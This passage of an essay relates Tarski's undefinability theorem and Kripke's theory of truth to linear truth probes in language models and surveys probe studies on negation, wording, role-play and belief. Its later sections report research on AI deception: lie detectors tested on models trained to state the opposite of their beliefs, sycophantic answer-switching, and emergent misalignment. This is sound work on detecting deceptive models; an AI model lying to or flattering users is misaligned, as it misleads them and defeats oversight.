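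Once we replace True with an actual formula, L is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic that is either true or false, not a paradox. We reach a contradiction only if we also insist that the formula is always right. For any candidate formula, the argument gives us a specific sentence that the formula gets wrong.

### One formula for each level

Arithmetic can define truth for a large part of itself. Logicians sort its sentences by their *quantifiers*, the phrases "there is a number" and "for every number". The sentence "5 × 7 = 35" has no quantifiers, so it belongs to level 0. "There is a number x whose square is 1,764" belongs to level 1. "There is a number x such that, for every number y, x × y = x" belongs to level 2, because "for every" follows "there is". Each further switch between the two phrases raises the level by one. For each level n, a formula Trₙ satisfies Tarski's schema for every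 sentence of that level.

At level 0, the formula Tr₀ only has to describe how to calculate and compare both sides of an equation, and how to deal with "not", "and" and "or". Tr₁ holds of "There is a number x such that A(x)" if there is a number m such that Tr₀ holds of A(m). In the example, m is 42. Tr₂ holds of "There is an x such that, for every y, A(x, y)" if there is an m such that Tr₀ holds of A(m, k) for every k. Here m is 0.

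A truth predicate needs quantifiers to match those in the sentences it covers, but a formula is a finite string of symbols and can contain only finitely many. *Godel Diffeomorphisms* (2020) explains that a single truth predicate covering every level would therefore seem to need infinite logical complexity. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017) uses a simpler measure, in which every quantifier and every connective such as "and" adds one to a sentence's complexity, but each predicate still covers sentences only up to some finite complexity.

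Applied to Tr₁, the diagonal argument gives a sentence L which says that Tr₁ does not hold of L. Written out in full, L begins with "for every", so it does not belong to level 1. If we have built Tr₁ to hold only of level 1 sentences, it does not hold of L, so L is a true sentence that Tr₁ misses. A formula for a higher level can include L, but that formula has a diagonal sentence of its own.

No single one of these formulas covers every sentence, but together they can support a general conclusion about proofs. Artemov (2019), in *The Provability of Consistency*, uses them to argue that no proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, can end in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Any given proof has finitely many lines, so some level n is high enough to cover them all. Trₙ holds of every axiom in the proof, and the rules of inference preserve this property, so Trₙ holds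 of every line. It does not hold of 0 = 1, so 0 = 1 is not one of the lines.

We can carry out this reasoning in Peano arithmetic for any given proof, and a simple procedure finds the right n for each. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a single formula that would do this for all proofs at once. Artemov goes further and says that arithmetic thereby establishes its own consistency, contrary to the usual reading of Gödel, but the point about truth does not depend on that claim.

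### Is a partial truth predicate about truth?

Trₙ holds of exactly those sentences that are true and belong to level n. We could say that it is about truth but has a limited range, or that it is about a narrower property, being true and of level n, and covers that property completely. We face the same choice with the city feature, but we know everything about how Trₙ works, and the question that remains is partly about truth.

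*Deflationists* hold that truth has no underlying nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), they deny that it consists in correspondence to the facts, coherence with a set of beliefs or what people would accept at the end of inquiry. On their view, the instances of Tarski's schema cover more or less all there is to know about truth. Trₙ satisfies every instance at its level, and it can't fail to capture the nature of truth if truth has none. A deflationist can therefore say that Trₙ is truth for the sentences at its level.

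However, deflationists also think we need the word "true" mainly to endorse many sentences at once, as in "Everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true." No Trₙ can express this, because Peano arithmetic proves sentences of every level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) calls the definable predicates "truly redundant", since arithmetic can already express whatever they express. So Trₙ has all the content that a deflationist could ask for at its level, but it cannot express the generalizations for which deflationists mainly want a truth predicate.

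On a substantive theory, truth consists in something, such as correspondence, and satisfying the schema is not enough. A predicate could hold of "snow is white" if snow is white, of "grass is green" if grass is green, and of nothing else. It would satisfy the schema for both sentences, but it would only be a list and would not specify what the truth of one sentence has in common with the truth of the other.

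Trₙ is much better than the list because it determines whether a sentence is true from the sentence's structure. It applies the same rule for "and" to any two sentences, and the result ultimately depends on which numbers are equal. A correspondence theorist could reasonably accept that this captures part of what truth is. Tarski found the instances of the schema too weak on their own, because even all of them together do not prove the general law that, for every sentence, either it or its negation is true.

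The narrower description seems right for any one of these formulas taken alone, but it leaves out that a single recipe produces the whole series, adding quantifiers in the same way each time. If we had only Tr₂, we couldn't tell whether to think of it as truth cut off at level 2. Given the recipe, it is natural to see Tr₂ as one stage in a definition of truth, because the recipe also gives the right formula for level 200. The generality is in the recipe, since no formula it produces is fully general. A network could also have several narrow features that it builds from simpler parts in the same way. To learn this, we would have to study how the network constructs the features, since testing one of them wouldn't be enough.

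### Truth with gaps

We can also avoid the contradiction without levels, by keeping a single word "true" that applies to sentences containing that word and giving up only the instances of the schema that cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Vann McGee that there are uncountably many ways to keep as many instances as possible without contradiction. Some of the resulting theories also prove false statements of arithmetic. Defining "being about truth" as satisfying the largest consistent part of the schema would therefore not give a single standard, because many parts would qualify as largest.

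In 1975, Saul Kripke proposed a more principled method. It starts with "true" applying to no sentences and adds sentences in stages. The first stage adds "Snow is white", because snow is white. The next adds "'Snow is white' is true", and so on. "Something that Jones said is true" becomes true as soon as one of Jones's statements does, even if others remain unsettled. False sentences accumulate in the same way.

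After some infinite number of stages, the process adds nothing new. By then it has settled a sentence A as true if and only if it has also settled "A is true" as true, so the word "true" works as we want for every sentence the process settles. It never settles the liar, because it would have to have settled the liar already. It never settles "This sentence is true" for the same reason, although we could declare that sentence true or false without contradiction.

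Kripke's predicate is partial in a different way from Trₙ. It applies to sentences about truth, sentences about those sentences, and so on, with no highest level, but some sentences never get a value. The liar is one of them. We want to say that the liar is not true, since the process never makes it true, but that claim has no value in Kripke's language either, so we have to make it from outside the language. Kripke also defined the predicate from outside, using set theory. So although his theory lets a language express claims about truth in general, the language still cannot express some facts about truth.

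### A sentence about its own probe

Abel Jansma's 2026 essay *Truth is not a direction* applies the diagonal argument to truth probes. Jansma built a probe for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model, using 120 sentences labelled true or false. The probe measured how far each activation lay along the line from the average activation for false sentences to the average for true ones. Logistic regression converted this to a score between 0 and 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as TRUE. On 36 new sentences, the probe was right 94 per cent of the time, with an AUROC of 0.98. Its only mistakes were on arithmetic sentences, such as "five times seven is thirty-five".

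Jansma then gave the probe sentences like this one:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

The scores were erratic. Self-referential sentences are not always a problem, since the probe correctly classified "This sentence is written in English."

Jansma correctly concludes that no probe can exactly capture truth for a language rich enough to describe the probe, but is wrong to call the sentence a paradox. The sentence says that the probe's output is FALSE, so it is false if the output is TRUE and true if the output is FALSE. Either way, it has a definite truth value, which anyone can find by running the probe, and the probe is wrong about it.

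Jansma's sentence differs from the liar sentence because it is about what a piece of software does, not about truth. *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025) considers a sentence that says its own truth value is "false". Either truth value leads to a contradiction, so the paper concludes that we can't assume that every meaningful sentence has a definite truth value. Jansma's sentence gives us no such reason for doubt, because the probe's output determines whether it is true.

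We can put a person in the same position by asking, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" Someone who has to say yes or no will answer wrongly, but other people can give the right answer afterwards. We wouldn't conclude that the person doesn't understand truth. Likewise, a second probe could classify Jansma's sentence correctly, since the sentence is about the first probe's output, though the second probe would be wrong about a similar sentence that mentions it. Every probe misclassifies some sentence of this kind, but another probe can classify that sentence correctly, just as a higher formula in arithmetic can correctly classify a sentence that Tr₁ gets wrong.

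The erratic scores add little to the argument. A perfectly steady score would have been just as wrong, because the error follows from the wording of the sentence and not from anything about Qwen. The scores are consistent with the fact that the model cannot know what a probe attached to its activations will report. If the sentence were instead "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to TRUE", the probe would be correct whatever it output, but that success would be equally weak evidence about whether it had found a truth direction.

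### Scores between 0 and 1

The argument seems to depend on there being only two possible outputs, but a probe's score can be anything from 0 to 1. Perhaps a score of 0.5 could count as neither true nor false. This approach works for the ordinary liar if we allow degrees of truth. Suppose "This sentence is not true" is true to degree x. Since the sentence is equivalent to its own negation, it should also be true to degree 1 − x. Then x = 1 − x, which gives x = 0.5, so the liar can be half true without contradiction.

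Jansma shows that a different sentence brings the problem back: "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5." If its score x is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1, so the score is wrong by 1 − x, which is more than 0.5. If x is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should score 0, so the score is wrong by x. Any score a probe gives this sentence is therefore wrong by at least 0.5.

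The liar sentence's correct score falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as its actual score rises, so the two must be equal at some point. For the second sentence, the correct score jumps from 1 to 0 at the threshold and never equals the actual score. We could avoid this by excluding sentences that state exact facts about scores, but then the probe would not cover all of English. In any case, a logistic probe's score estimates how likely a sentence is to carry the label "true", not how true the sentence is. A score of 0.5 means only that the probe rates both labels equally likely.

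We could also let the probe decline to answer, so that its three possible outputs are TRUE, FALSE and NO ANSWER. It could then avoid an error on Jansma's original sentence, but it still could not correctly classify the sentence "The probe's output for this sentence is not TRUE." An output of TRUE makes this sentence false and an output of FALSE makes it true, so both are errors. If the probe declines to answer, the sentence is true and the probe has missed it. Declining replaces a wrong answer with a gap, much as in Kripke's theory, but the probe still does not identify every truth.

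### What the theorem does not explain

The diagonal argument proves that every probe misclassifies, or fails to classify, at least one sentence that describes its own output. It doesn't limit how well a probe can classify sentences about anything else. Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probe reversed its scores on statements with "not", but none of those statements mentioned the probe, and probes in the middle layers of the same model classified them well. Failures on counting or unfamiliar topics don't follow from Tarski's theorem either. We have to explain them by what the model computes and what data the probe was trained on.

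If anything, the comparison with arithmetic suggests that negation should be easy. The rule that "not A" is true if and only if A is not true belongs to level 0, and every formula in the series includes it. A feature that fails on negation lacks one of the simplest parts of a definition of truth.

Probes do face another limit in principle, which, unlike undefinability, already applies to sentences of level 1. A formula can define truth for level 1 without giving us a way to find out which sentences of that level are true, but a probe has to produce an answer. Saitou and Noguchi also verified a theorem of Alonzo Church's, which implies that no program can decide, for every sentence, whether Peano arithmetic proves it. The statement that a proof exists is a sentence of level 1, because it says that some number codes a proof. So no program can correctly classify every sentence of even that level.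 However, this limit concerns methods that would work for sentences of any length, and a language model accepts only texts up to a certain length. A large enough table of answers could in principle be right about every sentence of arithmetic within that length.

These limits affect what we can require of a truth feature. As we have been using the phrase, a representation with full generality may make occasional errors, and one unavoidable error on a sentence designed to cause it could count as occasional. But if sentences about a system's own verdicts count as a separate kind of case, then nothing that has to give a verdict on every sentence represents truth in full generality, and that includes people. It would be odd to conclude that nobody ever thinks about truth. Only avoidable errors should make us doubt that a feature is about truth, such as the mistake Jansma's probe made about five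 times seven. That sentence is at level 0, where a short calculation gives the right answer.

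## How far do the truth features of language models reach?

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of OPT-6.7b, a language model from Meta. Their 6,084 statements covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. Each network was trained on five of these topics and did fairly well on the sixth, which suggested that the model might use one representation of truth for all of them. Marks and Tegmark soon reported similar results with linear probes.

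Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on LLaMA 30b and then tested the probes on negated statements. Five of the six probes, trained on sentences like "The earth orbits the sun", did worse than chance on sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the plain statements and 550 negated statements about companies, but even these did poorly on negated scientific facts.

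They also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that uses no labels. For a statement and its negation, the probe produces two numbers between 0 and 1, p⁺ and p⁻. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes pairs that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes probabilities near 0.5. But a probe that gives 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it has a total penalty of zero and is right only half the time. Burns and colleagues tried to remove this cue by adjusting for the average activation of each group. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but their probes still had a very low total penalty and an accuracy of 50 to 57 per cent.

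Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a fix that uses two directions instead of one. Their classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95 per cent accuracy. The two directions help explain why the earlier probes did worse than chance.

### Reversal and chance

Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for a statement with it. On the account that Bürger and colleagues give, activations vary with t along a general truth direction and with t × p along a second direction. Four statements about Paris have these values:

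| Statement | t | p | t × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 1 | −1 | −1 |

If no training statement contains "not", p is always 1, so t and t × p are equal and the probe cannot tell them apart. It learns a mixture of the two directions. Suppose that the directions are at right angles and that the probe uses the difference between the average true and the average false activation. Its score is then proportional to

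t × G + t × p × P

where G and P are the shares of the truth-related variation that lie along the general and the second direction. A plain statement scores t × (G + P), which always has the right sign. A negated statement scores t × (G − P), which has the wrong sign whenever P is larger than G.

Poulis and colleagues measured both shares throughout Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, P was about 0.38 and G about 0.1, so the formula gives −0.28 for a true negated statement and 0.28 for a false one. At layer 12, both were about 0.33, so the formula gives 0 and predicts chance performance. By layer 16, the general direction had the larger share. The formula is only approximate for logistic regression probes like theirs, but it fits both the reversal in layers 4 to 10 and the good performance in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12, so their two directions may describe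 a transitional stage in the model's processing.

The reversal gave an AUROC near 0. If the early-layer feature had stopped working on sentences with "not", its scores would have been unrelated to truth, and the AUROC would have been near 0.5. With 478 statements, half of them true, chance would rarely move it more than about 0.05 from that value. The feature must therefore be tracking some property that goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

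Close association is a better candidate than sentence polarity for what the early probes capture, since the last column of the table is 1 exactly when the city and the country belong together. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the probes mainly capture polarity, or whether the sentence contains "not". This can't be quite right, because a feature that detected only "not" would give every statement without it the same score, and so could not separate the true ones from the false.

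However, the same column also gives the truth value that each sentence would have without its "not", so the early layers may instead be computing that value. Results on arithmetic slightly favour the association explanation. If the early layers could compute the truth of plain statements in general, probes should also work there on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", but Poulis and colleagues could read the truth of sums only at much later layers. This is weak evidence, since the model may need more layers to do the sum.

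### Counting, sums and instructions

When a probe fails on a new kind of statement, training a second probe on that kind helps show why. If the second probe works, the activations contain the answer and the first probe was using the wrong direction. If it also fails, the model may not have computed the answer, or may encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read.

Poulis and colleagues tested how well truth probes generalize on counting statements. A probe trained on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. A model can judge the two-city statements by checking each city separately, without counting, so the first probe may have found a truth feature that covers only such simple facts. The model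 may also have a broader truth direction that the two-city statements were too uniform to identify. Junteng Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that truth probes generalized better after training on more than 40 datasets, so at least some failures of this kind are due to narrow training data.

The score of 0.82 needs a separate explanation, because that probe was trained on exactly the right kind of statement. Performance dropped once the lists had three cities and fell little further with four or five. The model probably has trouble counting.

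Sums show the same difficulty more clearly. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums scored an average of 0.96 on city statements, including negated ones and ones joined by "and". Yet it did much worse on sums with two steps, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", and worse still on sums with three. A feature that was only about arithmetic would have done better on the longer sums than on the city statements. More likely, the model has not finished the calculation when it reaches the full stop. People who haven't yet worked out a long sum can't say whether the answer beside it is right either, but we wouldn't conclude that their idea of truth leaves out long sums.

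Truth directions also depend on the wording around a statement. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple city statements, the truth directions with and without these additions were almost at right angles, and probes trained in one setting often did badly in the other. But the instruction also made some probes more general. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly to the simple city statements without the instruction, but scored 0.96 with it.

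There is some reason to suspect that the content changed along with the direction, although a network could represent the same property along different directions in different settings. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed the "Answer" cue, the directions were again very similar to those without any instruction. After "Answer:", the model is about to produce a word such as "yes" or "no", and a probe at that point could be detecting which word is coming. A nonsense opening, "Green table running bright", also shifted the directions when the cue was present, though by less.

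### Negation in stronger models

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues that Levinstein and Herrmann's result was due to the model they used, not their probes. It tested four kinds of probe, trained on plain statements, on the negations of the same statements, one topic at a time. With Llama-2-7B, all of them failed on all six topics. With Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B they succeeded on four, with Llama-3.1-70B on five, and with its instruction-tuned version on all six. The kind of probe also made little difference in the stronger models.

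A topic counted as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5, so some of these successes may be weak. The choice of layer may also matter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* used layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, near the layer where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. We would expect an AUROC just above or below 0.5 there, and the same probes might have succeeded on more topics a few layers later. The differences between models therefore partly reflect which stage of processing was probed in each.

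A control experiment shows that the probes do not create the truth direction themselves. When *Probing the Geometry of Truth* replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, the four probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for all four with the real weights. The separation therefore comes from what the model learned in training, but the experiment does not show whether the model learned truth or association.

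The probes also generalized from simple statements to statements joined by "and" or "or", although on three topics they did worse with "or". This may again be a sign of association. "Paris is in France or Paris is in Australia" is true, but its second half pairs names that don't belong together, so a feature that added up associations would give the statement a middling score. Such a feature would do better with "and", because a true "and" statement contains only matching pairs.

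Question answering is a harder test for association, because the wrong answers are often plausible. Probes trained only on simple statements still distinguished right from wrong answers to general-knowledge and exam questions better than chance. They even did better on the exam questions than most probes trained on such questions, perhaps because simple statements give clearer examples of truth. False examples earlier in the prompt made almost no difference.

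*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested a probe in practice by using it to filter the model's own answers to trivia questions. The model's answers were right 55 per cent of the time overall, and those the probe accepted were right 64 per cent of the time. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93 per cent of the right answers and about 65 per cent of the wrong ones. Some of those errors may come from the probe's cut-off rather than its direction.

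### Typos, translation and medical notes

A feature that is about truth should respond in the same way to "The city of Paris is in France" if we misspell a word. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested ten models with altered statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to that of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated statements into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity:

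perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token given the earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and more surprising text has a higher perplexity.

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original simple statements and fell steadily as typos and changes to punctuation and word order raised the perplexity. Translation barely affected perplexity but lowered the AUROC sharply. On exam questions, the decline was about as steep for those the model could answer correctly as for the whole set.

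Haller and colleagues trained new probes for every altered version, so the decline was not caused by old probes failing on unfamiliar text. If the feature had switched to tracking falsehood, a new probe would have learned the opposite sign. The decline must mean that the activations contained less information about truth, at least in a form the probes could use. But this may have little to do with how the model represents truth. A typo in "Dortmund" might stop the model from recalling where Dortmund is, and then it could not work out whether the statement is true, so there would be no result for a truth feature to represent.

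Negation was the exception, since new probes trained on negated statements did as well as the originals. Haller and colleagues infer that earlier failures with negation came from the probes and not from the model's representations. This doesn't follow, because a new probe could score almost perfectly on negated statements by flipping the sign of a feature for association. To find out whether the model treats plain and negated truths alike, we have to use the same probe on both.

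Larger models were not more robust to altered wording. With one kind of probe, performance declined most steeply on Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model Haller and colleagues tested, though asking models directly whether a statement was true worked slightly better as size increased. A probe on a larger model has more parameters to fit from the same number of statements, so the decline may partly reflect how hard the probe was to train.

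Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated several changes that other studies had mixed together. They took 500 questions from a US medical exam, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and a casual internet post. They trained probes for four models on the textbook versions, and the probes' average AUROC on new questions in the same style was 0.775.

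Changing the style lowered the probes' scores by an average of 0.095, and clinical notes were the hardest style. Moving to new medical specialties lowered the scores by only 0.031. Clinical notes and internet posts had six to seven times the perplexity of the original exam questions, so unusual wording does not always reduce performance as much as Haller and colleagues found. For the two stronger models, the probes also worked about as well on 84 questions from real patients as on the imitations.

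The larger losses came from switching to other medical exams. The AUROC fell by 0.12 on one set of questions and by 0.21 on another, from an Indian entrance exam, where it ranged from 0.52 to 0.60. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of the Indian questions in the format of the US exam, which made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561). They suspect the cause is the way examiners write the wrong answers.

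If so, the probe may have been relying on plausibility. A feature for plausibility would work when the wrong answers are less plausible than the right ones and would fall to chance when they are equally plausible. It would reverse only if the wrong answers were usually more plausible. The models may also not know the answers to the Indian questions, in which case a feature for truth would do no better.

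Some of the errors clearly come from the probes. For one model, the best cut-off for calling an answer correct ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A probe with a fixed cut-off would make many mistakes even if its direction ranked the answers perfectly. But Mishra and colleagues found that the probes also systematically rejected correct sentences with an explicit negation. An average over all sentences can hide this kind of failure because most sentences have no negation.

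### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most truth probes can only label a statement true or false, but some statements seem to fit neither label. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and tested probes on 16 open models. They let two-way probes abstain by using conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. They counted the result as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one label. The probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false.

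This looks more like a fault in the probes than in the models. The probes were trained only on true and false statements, so they hadn't learned where to put anything else. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a probe on all three labels, using every word of the statement rather than just the end. It performed much better and generalized better to new topics. Steering along its "true" direction also raised the probability of correct words more than steering along the direction from a simple two-way probe.

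It is less clear that "neither" is the right verdict on a statement about a city that doesn't exist. Bertrand Russell would have called such a statement false, and on his view a probe that does the same has made no mistake. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define the three labels by how strongly a model's knowledge supports a statement or its negation. On this definition, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" would count as neither for a model that had never come across Bissau, although the statement is false. The third label therefore concerns whether the model knows enough to judge a statement.

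They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, and concluded that models do not encode truth and falsehood along a single line. This may be partly because of the third label, since their "true" direction has to separate true statements from invented ones as well as from false ones. If the three groups were points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the directions that pick out any two of them would be 120 degrees apart, not 180. So the finding may only mean that invented statements form their own group, perhaps because the names in them are unfamiliar.

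Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, compared statements about invented names with statements from familiar fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" (from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*). They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. Then they relabelled the invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted the real truths it no longer classified as true. These made up 2.1 per cent of the test statements about cities, 4.5 per cent of those about medicines and 32.7 per cent of those about word definitions. When they relabelled the fictional statements instead, the figures were 0.4, 0.6 and 4.1 per cent.

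Only the probe's labels changed in this experiment, not the model, although Dies and colleagues describe these losses as retractions of the model's beliefs. The experiment shows that invented statements lie close to factual ones in activation space and that fictional ones lie further away, so a probe has to shift its boundary more to include the invented ones. The figure for word definitions may also be high because that dataset contains 3,500 invented statements and only 2,469 true ones, so most of the statements labelled true after the relabelling were invented.

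In a separate experiment, Dies and colleagues tested the models' behaviour by putting 100 of the invented or fictional statements before each question, which asked whether a true statement was correct. After invented statements, the models stopped accepting between 21 and 36 per cent of the true statements. Fictional statements had a smaller effect on every topic. The context could have changed the models' processing here, so this experiment is better evidence that unfamiliar content disturbs judgements of truth.

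### Role-play

When a model plays Charles Darwin, it may output the statement that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, as many physicists of Darwin's time believed. A probe's score for this statement should rise if the probe tracks what the model is likely to output, but stay low if it tracks what the model treats as true.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested this with 15 historical characters, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. It scaled scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. After training on answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, but false statements that the character would have believed scored only 0.05 higher than before. When challenged, the model maintained these statements only 14 per cent of the time.

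This is good evidence that the probe does not simply track what the model would say. However, these statements scored 0.43 after training, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average for false statements. The probe may partly respond to plausibility or to whether people have ever believed a claim.

The scores moved further when training changed the model more deeply. *Emergent misalignment* happens when training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. In Llama 3.3 70B, it raised the scores of falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the model now stood by 56 per cent of false statements across a range of topics. The historical facts had not changed, so a feature about truth would now be wrong about more of the falsehoods about atrocities, while a feature about what the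 model accepts might have made no new mistakes.

The scores match the model's behaviour only loosely, though. Another kind of character training, based on a written description of the character's outlook, raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.12, but the model stood by them 62 per cent of the time. Training can also change the truth direction itself. After emergent misalignment, the old and new directions were about 55 degrees apart, so *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained a new probe for each altered model.

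### Small models and large ones

Most of these results come from models that are small by current standards. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, Mishra and colleagues 2 to 8 billion, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad about 3 to 14 billion. The largest models in the work on negation, altered wording and role-play had 70 billion. All the models in these studies are open, so anyone can download and inspect them. The strongest models today are closed, and their developers generally don't let outsiders read the activations.

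We therefore can't assume that the strongest models have the same narrow features. Marks and Tegmark suggested that small models represent surface properties of text, somewhat larger ones represent properties such as close association, and the largest may represent truth. The results on negation fit this suggestion, but Haller and colleagues' results on altered wording do not.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two detectors were probes on activations, one used the probabilities of the model's words, and one used the model's written reasoning. When prompts gave the models a reason to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. The first three did much worse on 13 models that had learned in training to say the opposite of what they believed. The fourth was still right 82 per cent of the time on these models,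 partly because Cooney had used the same written reasoning to check what they believed.

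## Which feature represents truth when the most general one is not the one the model uses?

A lie detector should ideally read a feature that works on every subject, but the model may not rely on that feature for its answers. Ying and colleagues found signs of this in Llama models. They could fit a single direction that separated true from false across many kinds of statement, but pushing a model's activations along such a direction made its answers slightly worse. Pushing them along directions that worked for only one kind of statement mostly made the answers slightly better.

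So far we have treated both a feature's breadth and the model's use of it as evidence about what the feature represents. If the broadest feature is not the one the model uses, we have to decide which of the two represents truth, if either does. The decision also affects whether we can say that the model believes anything.

### Four standards for a belief

Economists can measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a language model can't be paid if it wins. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore examine the model's internal representations and propose four standards for calling one belief-like.

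- **Accuracy.** The feature should mostly be right about statements where we would expect the model to know the answer. True beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success, and a feature that was usually wrong couldn't do that.
- **Coherence.** Its values for related statements should fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and a statement and its negation should get opposite ones. The feature should also cover logical combinations, such as two statements joined by "and".
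- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the feature should work on every subject. A direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail, even though it was the same direction.
- **Use.** The model should draw on the feature to produce its output, as a person draws on a belief. Suppose it is raining and a user asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes the model recommend the newspaper, that is evidence of use.

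Accuracy and use correspond to Harding's conditions of information and use, but coherence and uniformity have no counterpart among Harding's conditions. All four standards are matters of degree. People's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall between having one truth direction for every sentence and having no consistent direction even within a narrow subject.

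They call uniformity a *pragmatic* requirement because it is meant to make the representation useful to us. If we had to look in a different place for every sentence, we might still say the model as a whole tracks truth, but we couldn't find out what it believes about a question we can't answer ourselves. What counts as uniform also depends on our methods. Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers when sentences are logically more complex. A theory that predicted the right layer for each sentence would let us treat features at different layers as one uniform representation.

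Whether a model uses a feature doesn't depend on our methods, but it can be hard to test because the effect we should expect depends on what else the model is doing. More accurate beliefs should make an honest model's answers more accurate, but they should also make a deceptive model better at deceiving.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* restates the standards as conditions on a single candidate representation, R. This shows how the standards can conflict, since a model might contain one feature that is uniform and another that it uses, but none that meets both conditions.

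### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and used five kinds of statements. Some were true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), some were empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), some were logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"), some were true in fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), and some were about whether an action was wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds. It produced the false ones in several ways, including adding "not", changing a number and substituting a wrong name, so the training data for these probes included negation, unlike the data for the earliest truth probes.

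They also collected two kinds of lie. For the first, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted this as a *sycophantic* lie, meaning one that pleases the user. They compared it with a case in which the same expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a feature for agreement would not distinguish them. Llama switched only 8.5 per cent of the time. A "lie" here means departing from the model's first answer, even if that answer was wrong. The results were almost the same when they used only questions the model had first answered correctly.

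For the second kind, the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by a true or false statement. Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies because the user had asked for falsehoods. They call this dataset *expectation-inverted*.

Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. They also transferred well among the five kinds of truth. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical statements. But they scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each dataset as the best separate probe. So there is a general direction that the narrower probes did not find.

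It is less clear that this general direction is about truth. After the prompt about a dishonest person, a truth feature should still score true statements above false ones. The labels in that dataset are reversed, so its AUROC should be close to 0. But the joint probe has a high AUROC there, so it must score *false* statements higher. That fits a feature for honesty, or for doing what the user expects, better than a feature for truth. The narrower probes fit neither description well on that dataset, because an AUROC of 0.55 is far from both 0 and 1.

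### Comparing two directions

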